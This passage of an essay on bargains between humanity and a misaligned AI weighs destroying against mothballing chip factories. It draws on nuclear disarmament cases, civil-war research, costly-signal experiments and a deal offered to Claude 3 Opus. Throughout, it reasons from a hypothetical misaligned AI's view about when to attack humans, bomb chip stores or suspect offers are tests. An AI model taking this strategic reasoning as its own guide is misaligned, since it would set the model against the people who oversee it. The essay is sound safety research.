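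A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 27 March, Israel bombed the heavy water plant beside the reactor, which needs heavy water to run. Al Arabiya's *Iran’s heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026) reported the IAEA's finding that the plant was no longer operational. It is unclear whether the strikes also hit the reactor.

The bombing destroyed the capacity that Iran's opponents could see, but it also left them knowing much less about what remained. Before June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify that stock since, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Before the war, Iran had also built centrifuges that it never installed, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive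 Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) lists their number as an open question.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but bombing started that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was. Iran maintained that month that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). American forces struck an Iranian missile site in the same week.

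Similarly, an AI that bombed a chip warehouse could expect to destroy the chips it knew about, but humans would then stop cooperating with its inspections, and it would have to guess how many chips they had hidden. This is one reason for an AI to leave a well-monitored reserve alone, even if it doesn't fear retaliation.

Opponents of storage could argue that Iran's reserve made the wars more likely. If Iran had scrapped its surplus centrifuges in 2016, it would have had to make thousands of new ones before it could alarm Israel, though it had the workshops to make them. Supporters could reply that the storage hall sat undisturbed while the agreement held, and that nobody attacked until Iran had gone far beyond the agreement's limits. Both arguments are plausible. Either way, Iran's ability to restart did not stop the United States from leaving the agreement. Restarting could embarrass and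 worry the United States but couldn't threaten its survival, whereas a rival AI might threaten the survival of a misaligned AI.

### Destroying the wrong part

In June 2008, North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor, which had produced the plutonium for its bombs, in front of foreign television crews. It had already tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and it kept the plutonium it had made. The United States helped pay for the demolition and took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October.

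The televised explosion destroyed the cooling tower, which was one of the easier parts of the reactor to do without. Within a year, North Korea had expelled the inspectors, said that it was extracting plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel again, and tested a second bomb. It never rebuilt the tower, but connected the reactor to a new water-pumping system, and by 2013 the reactor was running again. In 2010 it had also shown visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at the same site, a second route to the bomb that the demolition did not affect.

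Demolishing its cooling tower committed North Korea only for as long as it needed to work around the loss, although the tower's quick and irreversible collapse would pass a naive test of destruction. Humans would be making a similar gesture if they demolished the shell of a chip factory after trucking the lithography machines away. The AI would want humans to destroy whatever took longest to replace, and to know about any other route to the same result.

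South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them all. They finished in 1991, and South Africa then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

South Africa dismantled its bombs before inspectors arrived, so the IAEA had to use production records and the remaining uranium to judge whether the country had declared everything. It found nothing to suggest a hidden stock, although some foreign officials stayed suspicious for a while. Inspectors did see workers fill in the shafts that South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests. Dismantling the bombs in secret probably made disarmament easier for de Klerk, but it gave his opponents no reassurance for two years. Humans hoping to reassure an AI by destroying their factories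 would need to let it observe the destruction.

South Africa kept the weapons-grade uranium, the most valuable ingredient of its bombs. It melted the uranium down and stored it at the Pelindaba research centre, where roughly 220 kilograms remain by outside estimates. Later governments refused American requests to give it up. Since making the uranium is the slow part of building a simple bomb, South Africa could rearm much faster than a country starting from nothing. It hasn't tried to rearm in more than thirty years, and nobody has attacked it.

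South Africa had lost its reasons for wanting a bomb before it gave up its own, so its case doesn't prove that a half-mothballed capacity is safe. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the apartheid government was about to negotiate an end to its own rule. No enemy was waiting to see whether the uranium stayed in its vault, as one would be under the bargain.

In November 2007, armed intruders got through the electric fence at Pelindaba, where the uranium was stored, and shot a man in the emergency control room before escaping. They didn't reach the uranium, and nobody has established that they were after it. A store of advanced chips would tempt thieves, including any faction that wanted to build its own AI.

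### Libya, Ukraine and the price of disarming

Libya and Ukraine both handed the most important parts of their weapons capacity to the countries that wanted them gone, rather than storing them. In December 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month, American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, to Tennessee. Libya had no realistic way to get them back. In return, the United States and Europe ended sanctions, and Western governments became willing to host Gaddafi.

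In March 2011, NATO countries began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising in Libya, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless. When an American official proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's own disarmament in 2018, North Korean officials reacted so angrily that Trump briefly cancelled a summit with Kim Jong Un.

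There are good reasons to doubt that Gaddafi fell because he had disarmed. His engineers were years away from a bomb in 2003 and had struggled to run even small groups of centrifuges. NATO intervened because his army was advancing on rebel cities, and it might have done the same if the centrifuges had still been in Libya. Disarming also gained him seven fairly comfortable years, in which he might otherwise have faced sanctions or an American attack. Libya still had about half of its declared mustard agent in 2011, and the new government found chemical shells that Gaddafi had never declared, but neither stockpile deterred NATO.

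North Korea's argument doesn't depend on Libya having been close to a bomb, though. If Gaddafi had kept going, he might have had one by 2011, and NATO would then have thought much harder about attacking. He gave up a small chance of future protection. He needed that protection only when the uprising made him worth attacking, and by then it was too late to restart the program.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Over the following years, Ukraine blew up its missile silos, scrapped many of its heavy bombers and gave others to Russia, along with several hundred cruise missiles, to pay off gas debts. Ukrainian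 officials say that Russia has since fired some of those missiles at Ukraine.

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nothing else would reliably hold Russia off. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having done so and that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

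The strongest reply is that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. The warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would have had to take over or replace the control systems, and later build plants to maintain the warheads, while its economy was collapsing. Had it tried, the United States would probably have cut off aid, and Russia might have attacked in the 1990s to stop it. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack either. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine itself sent troops into Russia in 2024.

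Much of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that disarming gave the attacker a motive with the claim that it removed an obstacle. The first is hard to believe for either Libya or Ukraine, since neither NATO nor Russia went to war over weapons that were already gone. The second is more believable for Ukraine, provided it could have gained control of its warheads and survived the attempt, than for Libya, which would still have had to finish developing its deterrent.

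In the earlier model of grasping and contented AIs, destroying capacity keeps the peace only while the attacker would gain less from fighting than it would lose. Libya's attackers saw little to gain in 2004 but a great deal in 2011. Russia attacked Ukraine nearly twenty years after signing the memorandum, under a different president. An AI, or its successor, might likewise keep the bargain for a decade and then break it.

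Ukraine also shows that an opponent can still object to what is left after weapons are destroyed. Three days before the 2022 invasion, Vladimir Putin claimed that Ukraine intended to build its own nuclear weapons, and he pointed to its Soviet-era knowledge. No one has found such a programme, but Ukraine had nuclear engineers and a missile industry, which were enough for a pretext. Similarly, an AI looking for an excuse could always point to the people who used to work in the factories.

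### From sealed dumps to weapons beyond use

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) moved from storing its weapons to destroying them over five years, and its case is the most encouraging one for humans who want to postpone an irreversible step. The IRA had fought British rule in Northern Ireland for almost thirty years before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up a power-sharing government. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, refused to govern alongside the IRA's political partner, Sinn Féin, while the IRA kept its guns. Many IRA members saw handing them over as surrender. The dispute brought down the new government in February 2000, after ten weeks.

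In May 2000, the IRA offered to leave its weapons in their hidden dumps but let two outsiders inspect some of them. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government returned within weeks of the offer. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped to negotiate the end of apartheid. They visited dumps in June and October 2000 and in May 2001, and reported that nobody could have used the weapons without their noticing.

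The inspections did not satisfy unionists, who pointed out that the IRA still had the weapons in the sealed dumps and went on demanding that it disarm. In October 2001, the IRA put a first batch of weapons permanently beyond use, under an international commission led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain. Two more batches followed, and in September 2005 the commission reported that the IRA had disposed of what the commission believed to be the entire arsenal. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister witnessed the final disposals.

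The unionist leader Ian Paisley had demanded photographs of the disarmament, which the IRA refused as a humiliation. He doubted the result at first, but his party entered government with Sinn Féin in 2007. Nobody took advantage of the IRA's disarmament to crush it, even though its enemies, the main loyalist paramilitary groups, kept their weapons until 2009 and 2010. A British government assessment in 2015 concluded that the IRA still existed in a reduced form and that its members had access to some weapons. This remaining capacity worried people but did not bring down the settlement.

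Storage was useful here mainly because it gave each side several years to observe the other, while Britain released prisoners, reformed the police and withdrew troops. The IRA could also have used its weapons again if the government had turned against its members. It gave up the weapons permanently only after it had seen much of what it had been promised.

Humans might copy this sequence, starting with an inspected chip warehouse and shredding the chips later, but two features of the IRA case would be missing. First, the British army could wait because it could have coped with a return to violence, whereas an AI that waited might be risking its existence. Second, the IRA kept its ability to rearm. Anyone with money and contacts can buy rifles, so destroying them is more a gesture of good faith than a loss of power. The peace agreement also survived an attack by IRA dissidents who rejected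 it and killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh in August 1998, but a bargain with an AI might not survive if a laboratory rejected it and kept building.

### Why armed groups refuse to disarm

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Serious negotiations took place in 17 of the civil wars, and in almost all of those the two sides drafted at least a ceasefire. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for the low settlement rate, which was that enemies in a civil war hate each other too much or want things they can't divide.

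Her explanation is that a civil war can't end in a settlement unless somebody disarms. Two countries that make peace can keep their armies, so a country that is cheated is not much worse off than before. But rebels and governments have to merge their forces under one state, and while they do, neither side can punish cheating or survive an attack. Knowing this, they refuse to sign, or they sign and then panic at the smallest violation.

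Walter thinks disarming slowly doesn't solve the problem, because each side still reaches a point where it can't defend itself, and an opponent who means to cheat only has to wait for it. She thinks making the process nearly safe doesn't help much either, because a disarmament plan that was 95% free of risk would look fine on paper but still frighten people who would die in the other 5%.

A guarantor, an outside power that promised to protect both sides while they disarmed, changed the result. The table separates the wars in which the two sides never seriously negotiated, because a guarantee could only have helped where there were talks.

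| Civil wars ending 1940–1990 | Settlement lasted five years | No lasting settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiations without one | 2 | 9 |
| No serious negotiations | 0 | 24 |

The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, support the theory. Walter found that the rival parties there relied on generals and tribes whose loyalty they could buy, so they had no armies of their own to disband. An outside guarantee had a correlation of 0.84 with settlement, where 1 would be a perfect match, and no other explanation did nearly as well. A military stalemate made a settlement somewhat more likely, with a correlation of 0.38.

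Six successes out of six is a small sample. Even if guaranteed settlements failed 40% of the time, six out of six would succeed by luck about one time in twenty. Outside powers may also have chosen to guarantee the settlements that were likely to last anyway. Five years is also a lenient test of success. Walter counts the Lebanese settlement of 1976, which Syrian troops enforced, as a success, but most historians date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 peace held for eleven years before war resumed.

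Sudan's guarantee was the weakest of the six. Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, gave the southern rebels little more than his word, and his army deposed him two years later. The peace lasted another nine years, probably because the agreement let southerners keep some power. They got their own regional government and tax revenue, and half the soldiers and officers in the army's southern command. War returned in 1983, when Sudan's president abolished the regional government. Across her cases, Walter finds that a weaker guarantee was enough where the two sides kept more strength of their own.

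This counts in favour of keeping a reserve, since humans who retained some AI-building capacity would resemble a country that makes peace and keeps its army more than rebels who hand in their rifles. But one of Walter's results counts against it. If disarming is the main obstacle to settlement, wars over independence should be easier to settle, because the rebels could take their territory and keep their army. Only one of the seven separatist wars in her data ended in a settlement, and in that war, in Sudan, the rebels accepted self-rule instead of independence. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory for other reasons, including their reputation. An AI might also have reasons to reject a deal that left humans armed, however well the deal protected them.

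### Who would guarantee a bargain with an AI

According to Walter, a believable guarantor must have its own reasons to keep the peace, be strong enough to punish whichever side cheats, and show that it is willing to do so, usually by sending troops. Britain did this in Zimbabwe in 1979, where its Commonwealth force of 1,200 soldiers stood between the rebels' assembly camps and the Rhodesian army. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe called their presence "really vital". The agreement also placed many camps near the border so that his fighters could flee if the army attacked, and white Rhodesians could keep British citizenship. Humans as a whole would have no such refuge if an agreement with a misaligned AI failed.

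For a security guarantee to work, the guarantor also has to stay. In Vietnam and Laos, American forces left after the ceasefires of 1973, and the fighting soon resumed. Ukraine's position was worse, because Russia, one of the three countries that promised to respect its borders, was also the country most likely to attack it, and the other two had promised very little. They were to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

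It is hard to see who could guarantee an agreement between humanity and a misaligned AI. A neutral country would have a motive to do it but would be too weak. Anything strong enough to punish the AI would probably be another powerful AI, which humans would have just promised not to build. If other AIs already existed, one of them might act as guarantor, but humans would have to trust it more than they trusted the first. It might also take control, as Syria did in Lebanon, where the peacekeeping force stayed for almost thirty years and ran much of the country.

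Human compliance looks easier to guarantee than the AI's. Governments could police one another's factories, much as Britain restrained the Rhodesians, which would lower the risk of an unprovoked restart. But this would not stop the AI from cheating, so it would protect the AI, which needs protection less than humans do.

Writers on disarmament cite Libya and Ukraine far more often than Kazakhstan and Belarus, which, like Ukraine, inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia in the 1990s, but have not been invaded. Four countries have given up nuclear weapons they built or inherited: South Africa, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Of these, only Ukraine was later invaded. Four cases are too few to support a percentage, and nobody can say how any of these countries would have fared had it kept its weapons.

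Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but kept such poor records that it could not prove it had done so. The destruction earned Iraq no trust, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

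## Experiments on commitments with human subjects and language models

Many things changed at once in the historical cases, so it is hard to tell how much trust any single concession earned. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time. To compare destruction with mothballing, they should vary whether the side making a promise can still go back on it. Instead, they have mostly varied how much a side gives up by making a promise or threat.

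### What people make of a cost

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on threats that a sender could back up by paying a cost they couldn't recover. Quek chose at random which senders had a strong reason to stand firm, and those senders were more likely to pay. But receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid. The cost was low, at 2 on a scale that ran to 10, but according to game theory it should have been enough, because only a determined sender stood to gain by paying it. If an AI reacted like these receivers, humans could spend huge sums on closing their factories without gaining its trust.

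Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, then compared different kinds of cost. The subjects were 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that X's threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Each person read about one of four kinds of cost. Two were Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands, and Quek added two more:

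- With an instalment cost, X will pay over time whatever it does.
- With a reducible cost, X has already paid but gets the money back if it carries out the threat.

The subjects then rated how likely X was to go to war if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each figure in the table is the average for roughly 140 people.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
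| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. Quek thinks this supports Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender isn't determined enough to send a bigger one. Scrapping only the oldest chip factories would be a half-hearted signal.

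Guarding and maintaining a mothballed factory is mostly an instalment cost, and instalment costs worked worst. Even a high instalment cost raised the rating by only 0.35 over no cost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future payments, partly because the sender might stop making them. An AI could similarly doubt that a government would keep paying to maintain an idle factory.

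Reducible costs worked best. The equivalent for a promise would be a deposit that humans get back if they keep their word. Mothballing does nearly the opposite, because humans recover the value of their idle factories if they break their word and restart them. Quek mentions a reverse form of reducible cost that would make a threat less believable, but didn't test it.

The "no cost" column is a reason to be careful with all these figures. Its four groups differed only in wording, since a cost of nothing is the same whatever its kind. Yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high cost produced for any kind except reducible costs. Another reason for caution is that the subjects were onlookers, who lost nothing if they misjudged X.

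Politicians seem to read such signals much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how determined the politicians thought a country was, as they did for ordinary people. But judging a country in a survey is easier than acting on that judgement, and sunk costs made no difference in Quek's earlier games, where receivers had to act.

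People can also trust a promise more because it took effort, even when the effort doesn't make it more reliable. In an experiment in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), recipients trusted a promise more often if the sender had worked harder to make it, but the hardworking senders were not significantly more trustworthy than the others. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't say they believed the harder promises more. A careful AI might ignore this kind of effort, and based on Bradley's evidence, it would be right to do so.

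In all these experiments, the sender kept all its original options. Country X could still fight or back down, no matter how much it had paid. The results are therefore evidence about how well mothballing works as a costly signal, but they are very little evidence about the extra trust humans might earn by making a restart impossible.

### Penalties and lost options

Pledging a hostage, something valuable that a person forfeits by cheating, comes a little closer to removing an option. Experimenters usually study hostages in the trust game, in which the first player decides whether to trust the second, who then decides whether to honour that trust or cheat. Suppose the second player gets 60 by honouring trust and 90 by cheating. The first player should expect him to cheat and refuse to trust him, which leaves both worse off than if trust were given and honoured. If the second player can first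 pledge a hostage worth more than 30 to him, he no longer gains by cheating.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) identifies three ways a hostage can help. It can bind the person who pledges it, compensate the victim of cheating, or signal that the pledger is reliable. An employee who agrees to repay his training costs if he leaves early offers his employer some compensation. If he instead buys a house near the office, leaving becomes expensive for him, but his employer gets nothing if he leaves.

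In his survey, Raub concludes that people trust and cooperate much more when the victim of cheating would receive the hostage as compensation. The survey covers Raub and Keren's work on this question in *Hostages as a commitment device* (1993) and later experiments by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens. It includes evidence from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can cheat. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, by Keren and Raub, also discusses hostages in that game.

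This effect is of little use in a bargain with a misaligned AI. The AI gains nothing when humans scrap a factory, and it becomes stronger if they hand over their chips. Compensation is also worthless to an AI that a rival has already destroyed. It might work for smaller breaches that the AI would survive, such as when inspectors catch a laboratory assembling chips. Humans could agree to give the AI an amount of electricity or land for each breach.

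Raub's fuller model also includes people who break a commitment they meant to keep. An employee who means to stay may fall ill and lose his pledge anyway, so when accidents are likely, even honest people refuse to pledge anything very valuable. Humans who stored their reserve where the AI could bomb it would face the same risk, since a false alarm could lead the AI to destroy it even if they had acted honestly.

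The same model includes people who can't cheat because they have no opportunity to. Humans without AI-building capacity would be in that position. But in Raub's model, chance decides who has the opportunity, and the first player can't see the result. Humans would be giving up the opportunity on purpose, with the AI watching, so an experiment on destruction would need to add that choice.

Research on threats provides some evidence about how removing choice affects credibility. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by the strategist Kenneth Payne, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz on nuclear threats backed by automated systems. These threats may be more credible because people have less control over whether they are carried out. This supports Schelling's idea that losing an option can make a statement easier to believe. Whether people would be equally convinced by an opponent who makes himself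 harmless is a separate question.

There may be little other evidence of this kind. In *Bidding to Commit*, Barclay (2017) wrote that economists and biologists had theorised about the benefits of committing oneself, but few people had tested them. Barclay studied commitments that force others to concede a larger share, not ones that reassure an opponent.

### When power is about to shift

Destroying AI-building capacity is supposed to prevent a war that starts because one side expects to become weaker. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley used Fearon's model of preventive war to create that situation in a laboratory in 2009. Two players divide a resource worth 1 in each round. The first player proposes a split, and the second accepts it or fights. Fighting reduces each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes the whole resource in that round and all later ones. Both players know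 that the first player has a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance in later rounds.

After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. Tingley set the chance of continuing at 70% for one group of 36 students and at 30% for another. In theory, the second player should fight in the first round, whatever the offer, if

*δp₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

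where *δ* is the chance of continuing, *p₁* and *p₂* are the first player's odds before and after the shift, and *c* is the second player's cost of fighting.

At a 70% chance of continuing, the game lasts 3.3 rounds on average. The second player can expect about 2.1 (70% of 3.3, minus 0.2) by fighting at once. Even if he is offered everything in the first round and accepts, he gets only 1 for that round, and after that the first player needs to offer him only 0.24 a round to prevent a fight. His expected total is then about 1.6, so he should fight. At a 30% chance of continuing, the later rounds matter less, and he should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

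The students played against each of the 11 others in their session, then played them all again. In this second run, they rejected 61% of offers of 0.7 or more when the game was likely to continue, but only 35% when it was likely to end. For offers of all sizes, the rates were 63% and 51%, a gap that could more plausibly be due to chance. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) tested a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often when the future mattered more.

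In Tingley's game, a long future together encourages fighting, because a player who expects to be weak for a long time has more to gain by acting first. People usually expect it to encourage cooperation, and Thompson's argument that a patient AI would tax humans instead of robbing them depends on that. An AI with no natural lifespan might therefore treat humans gently if they posed no threat but be quick to attack them if they had a reserve.

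The students were more peaceful than the theory predicts, accepting 37% of first offers in a game where they should have rejected them all. Practice brought their play closer to the theory. The two groups rejected almost the same share of offers overall in the first run, and a gap opened between them only in the second. In a follow-up with a game theory class, students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games rejected first offers about 9 percentage points more often than those who hadn't, though that difference could be due to chance. An AI that understood the game better than the students did might fight more often.

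Tingley gave the players no way to solve the problem, and left later researchers to find out whether talking would be enough or whether players would need something costlier. Destruction would be simple to add to the game by letting the first player permanently fix his chance of winning at 30%. By the formula, his opponent would then have no reason to fight. Mothballing would let him fix it at 30% but return it to 70% later. Comparing how often the second player fought in the two versions would come close to testing the choice that humans face.

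### Concessions from someone you distrust

The players in these games began as strangers, but an AI deciding whether to trust humans might already be convinced that they want to destroy it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, criticise the usual assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is obvious. They argue that people accept information that fits their general beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so how costly a concession seems depends partly on the observer.

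Strong suspicion is hard to overcome even without bias. In the earlier example, sincere humans were two and a half times as likely as insincere ones to destroy their capacity. An AI that began 90% sure that humans planned to cheat, instead of 50%, would still be 78% sure after seeing them destroy it. If bias also led the AI to treat sincere humans as only 1.25 times as likely to destroy their capacity, it would be 88% sure.

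This is a problem for any signal, but it matters less for a commitment, which doesn't depend on sincerity. Strong distrust would therefore favour destruction, unless the AI was so suspicious that it assumed humans had hidden duplicates of everything they destroyed.

*Quick on the Draw* is even more discouraging for humans who want to make a reversible concession. In a survey experiment, a representative sample of Americans read about another country moving its army. They took the mobilisation of a small part of it as evidence of hostility, but they didn't see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Withdrawn troops can usually return, so some of this scepticism was reasonable. It would be useful to know whether the same people would have seen disbanding the army as more conciliatory.

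An AI with the same bias would give humans little credit for mothballing a hundred factories but blame them heavily for switching one machine back on. Routine maintenance would then be dangerous even if both sides had agreed to it in advance.

Group discussion may not help people judge how determined an adversary is. Kertzer reports a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and changed them less after new information arrived. Humans would probably rely on committees to judge the AI's concessions, so they might be slow to notice that it was keeping its word. An experiment on people can't show whether thousands of copies of an AI would behave like a committee too, or would all reason identically and gain nothing by conferring.

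### Language models as subjects

Researchers can now put AI systems themselves in these situations. Payne placed the most capable AI models available in simulated nuclear crises and observed their choices, because earlier writers had either theorised about how AI systems would reason under such pressure or asked people what they thought of AI's involvement. He describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated.

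Sophisticated reasoning in a simulation may partly repeat what the model read in training. Payne's title alludes to Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, and any large model has almost certainly trained on Schelling's ideas and on decades of commentary on the Cuban missile crisis. A model playing a president can write well about credibility because it can draw on what strategists have written. The results still have some value, since an escaped AI might have learned from the same books, but it could behave differently if it had goals of its own and something real to lose.

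A simulated nuclear crisis is also mainly a test of threats between armed opponents. It can show whether a model notices when a rival's actions don't match its words, which would matter in any bargain. To learn about mothballing, a researcher would have to let one side disarm and then see whether the other took advantage.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested something closer to a bargain in 2025. According to Transformer, they gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. In some versions, an objection could come with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. When they offered a deal, the model took it more than 75% of the time, and they did donate the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the model's objection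 directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

The test showed that a model would often accept a deal, but it didn't show that payment was the reason. It also didn't separate the effect of removing an option from the effect of paying a cost, because the researchers were free to keep the money until they donated it. The model gave up little by accepting, whereas an AI that left humans in place would risk its future on their promise.

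Models may have good reason to doubt such offers. Developers often put them in invented situations without telling them, to see whether they misbehave. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at Redwood Research, expects AIs to be wary because developers have a strong incentive to trick them into revealing that they are misaligned. A model that has learned this might treat a promise of disarmament as another test. Its answer would then depend on what it thought the experimenters wanted, so they would learn little about whether it believed the promise.

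### The missing experiment

In a direct test, one player would act as the misaligned AI and another as humanity. The AI player would learn whether the human player's AI-building capacity was destroyed, stored or still running, and then decide whether to attack.

In a first version, a computer could play the human's role and restart AI-building with probabilities that the AI player knows. This would separate the danger of an unprovoked restart (*q*) from that of a retaliatory one (*r*). Suppose that the AI player loses 10 points if it fights and 50 if a rival AI is built. Under the simple model used earlier, it should attack if its gain, before these losses, is more than 10 + 50(*r* − *q*) points.

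| What the human player can do | *r* | *q* | The AI player should attack if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restart (destruction) | 0 | 0 | It gains more than 10 |
| Restart only after an attack | 40% | 0 | It gains more than 30 |
| Restart only before an attack | 0 | 40% | Always, even for no gain |
| Restart at any time | 40% | 40% | It gains more than 10 |

The first and last rows are the most interesting to compare. The two dangers cancel out in the last row, so a calculating player should treat a reserve that humans can restart at any time exactly like a demolished factory. If players attacked the reserve more often, they would be reacting to the threat of betrayal more strongly than a calculating player would. If they attacked it less often, deterrence would be the stronger influence.

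A second version would put a person in the human role and let her decide whether to restart. She would lose the same number of points whether she destroyed, stored or kept the capacity, so that destruction couldn't sway the AI player just because of the points she gave up. In half of the games she would choose among the three options. In the other half the experimenter would choose at random and tell both players so, and the choice would then reveal nothing about her intentions. Destruction would be working as a commitment if it prevented attacks equally well in both halves, and as a signal if it prevented them only when she chose it.

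The experimenter could then make the game more realistic by adding a 10% chance that destruction leaves some capacity intact, or by letting the AI player try to steal the reserve. The experimenter could also vary the restart time, because a reserve that takes five rounds to restart may be too slow to deter anyone.

The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in the attack rate from 50% to 40%, if each person made one decision. Tingley had 36 in a group, though each made many decisions. His students took home $17 or $24 on average, depending on the group. A researcher can't ethically threaten players' lives, but could let one successful rival wipe out everything a player had earned, to test whether people become more cautious when they could lose it all.

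Language models could play the same game thousands of times cheaply. A thousand runs of one model are more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people, so the researcher would need several different models. She should also describe the game in many ways, since wording alone changed Quek's ratings so much. One version could be a dispute between two companies, one of which has scrapped or stored its machinery. A model that attacked the company but spared a country in the same position might be repeating what it had read about nuclear war.

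It is harder to give a model a stake in the outcome than to give a student one, because points may not matter to the model. The researcher could copy Greenblatt and Fish and turn the points into real donations, though their result suggests that money may not matter much to a model either. Developers also train their models to avoid causing harm, so a model might refuse to attack under any conditions. The experiment would then show that the training had worked, but not how a misaligned AI would respond if people destroyed or mothballed their capacity to build AI.

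## Engineering evidence on storing, restarting and rebuilding AI capacity

Storing AI-building capacity makes sense only if humans could restart it much faster than they could rebuild it. The gap differs for each part. Model weights can be running again within hours, while a neglected chip factory might take years to restart. No company appears to have shut an advanced chip factory for a decade with its tools inside and then restarted it, so some of the evidence must come from a fighter jet, a nuclear reactor and a material used in warheads.

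### Building and idling a chip factory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production late in 2024. Intel began building in Ohio in 2022 but later postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031, partly to save money.

Both companies could order tools from suppliers that were already in business. The hardest tool to replace is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns using light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it sold 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024. If humans scrapped 300 machines but left ASML alone, replacing them at 50 a year would take six years. If they also scrapped ASML's assembly halls and the German workshops that polish its mirrors, they would have to recreate the industry that builds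 the machines. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology in volume until about 2019. A second attempt would go faster because engineers would know the method works, but it could still take most of a decade.

Humans could make useful AI chips without EUV, though. TSMC used an older kind of lithography to make Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. Many more factories have the older machines, so an AI that wanted the destruction to last would have to ask for those factories too. Humans would then also lose the chips those factories make for cars, phones and hospital equipment.

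A chip factory is hard to mothball and slow to restart. Its clean rooms stay clean because fans constantly push filtered air through them. In February 2021, a winter storm forced Samsung to shut its factory in Austin, Texas. The outage lasted only days and all the staff were available, but production didn't return to nearly normal until about the end of March. In a longer shutdown, moisture would corrode the gas lines, vacuum pumps would seize, and bacteria would grow in the pipes for extremely pure water. A maintenance crew could prevent most of this by filling the tools with dry nitrogen and turning the pumps now and then, but the makers of spare parts could still go out of business.

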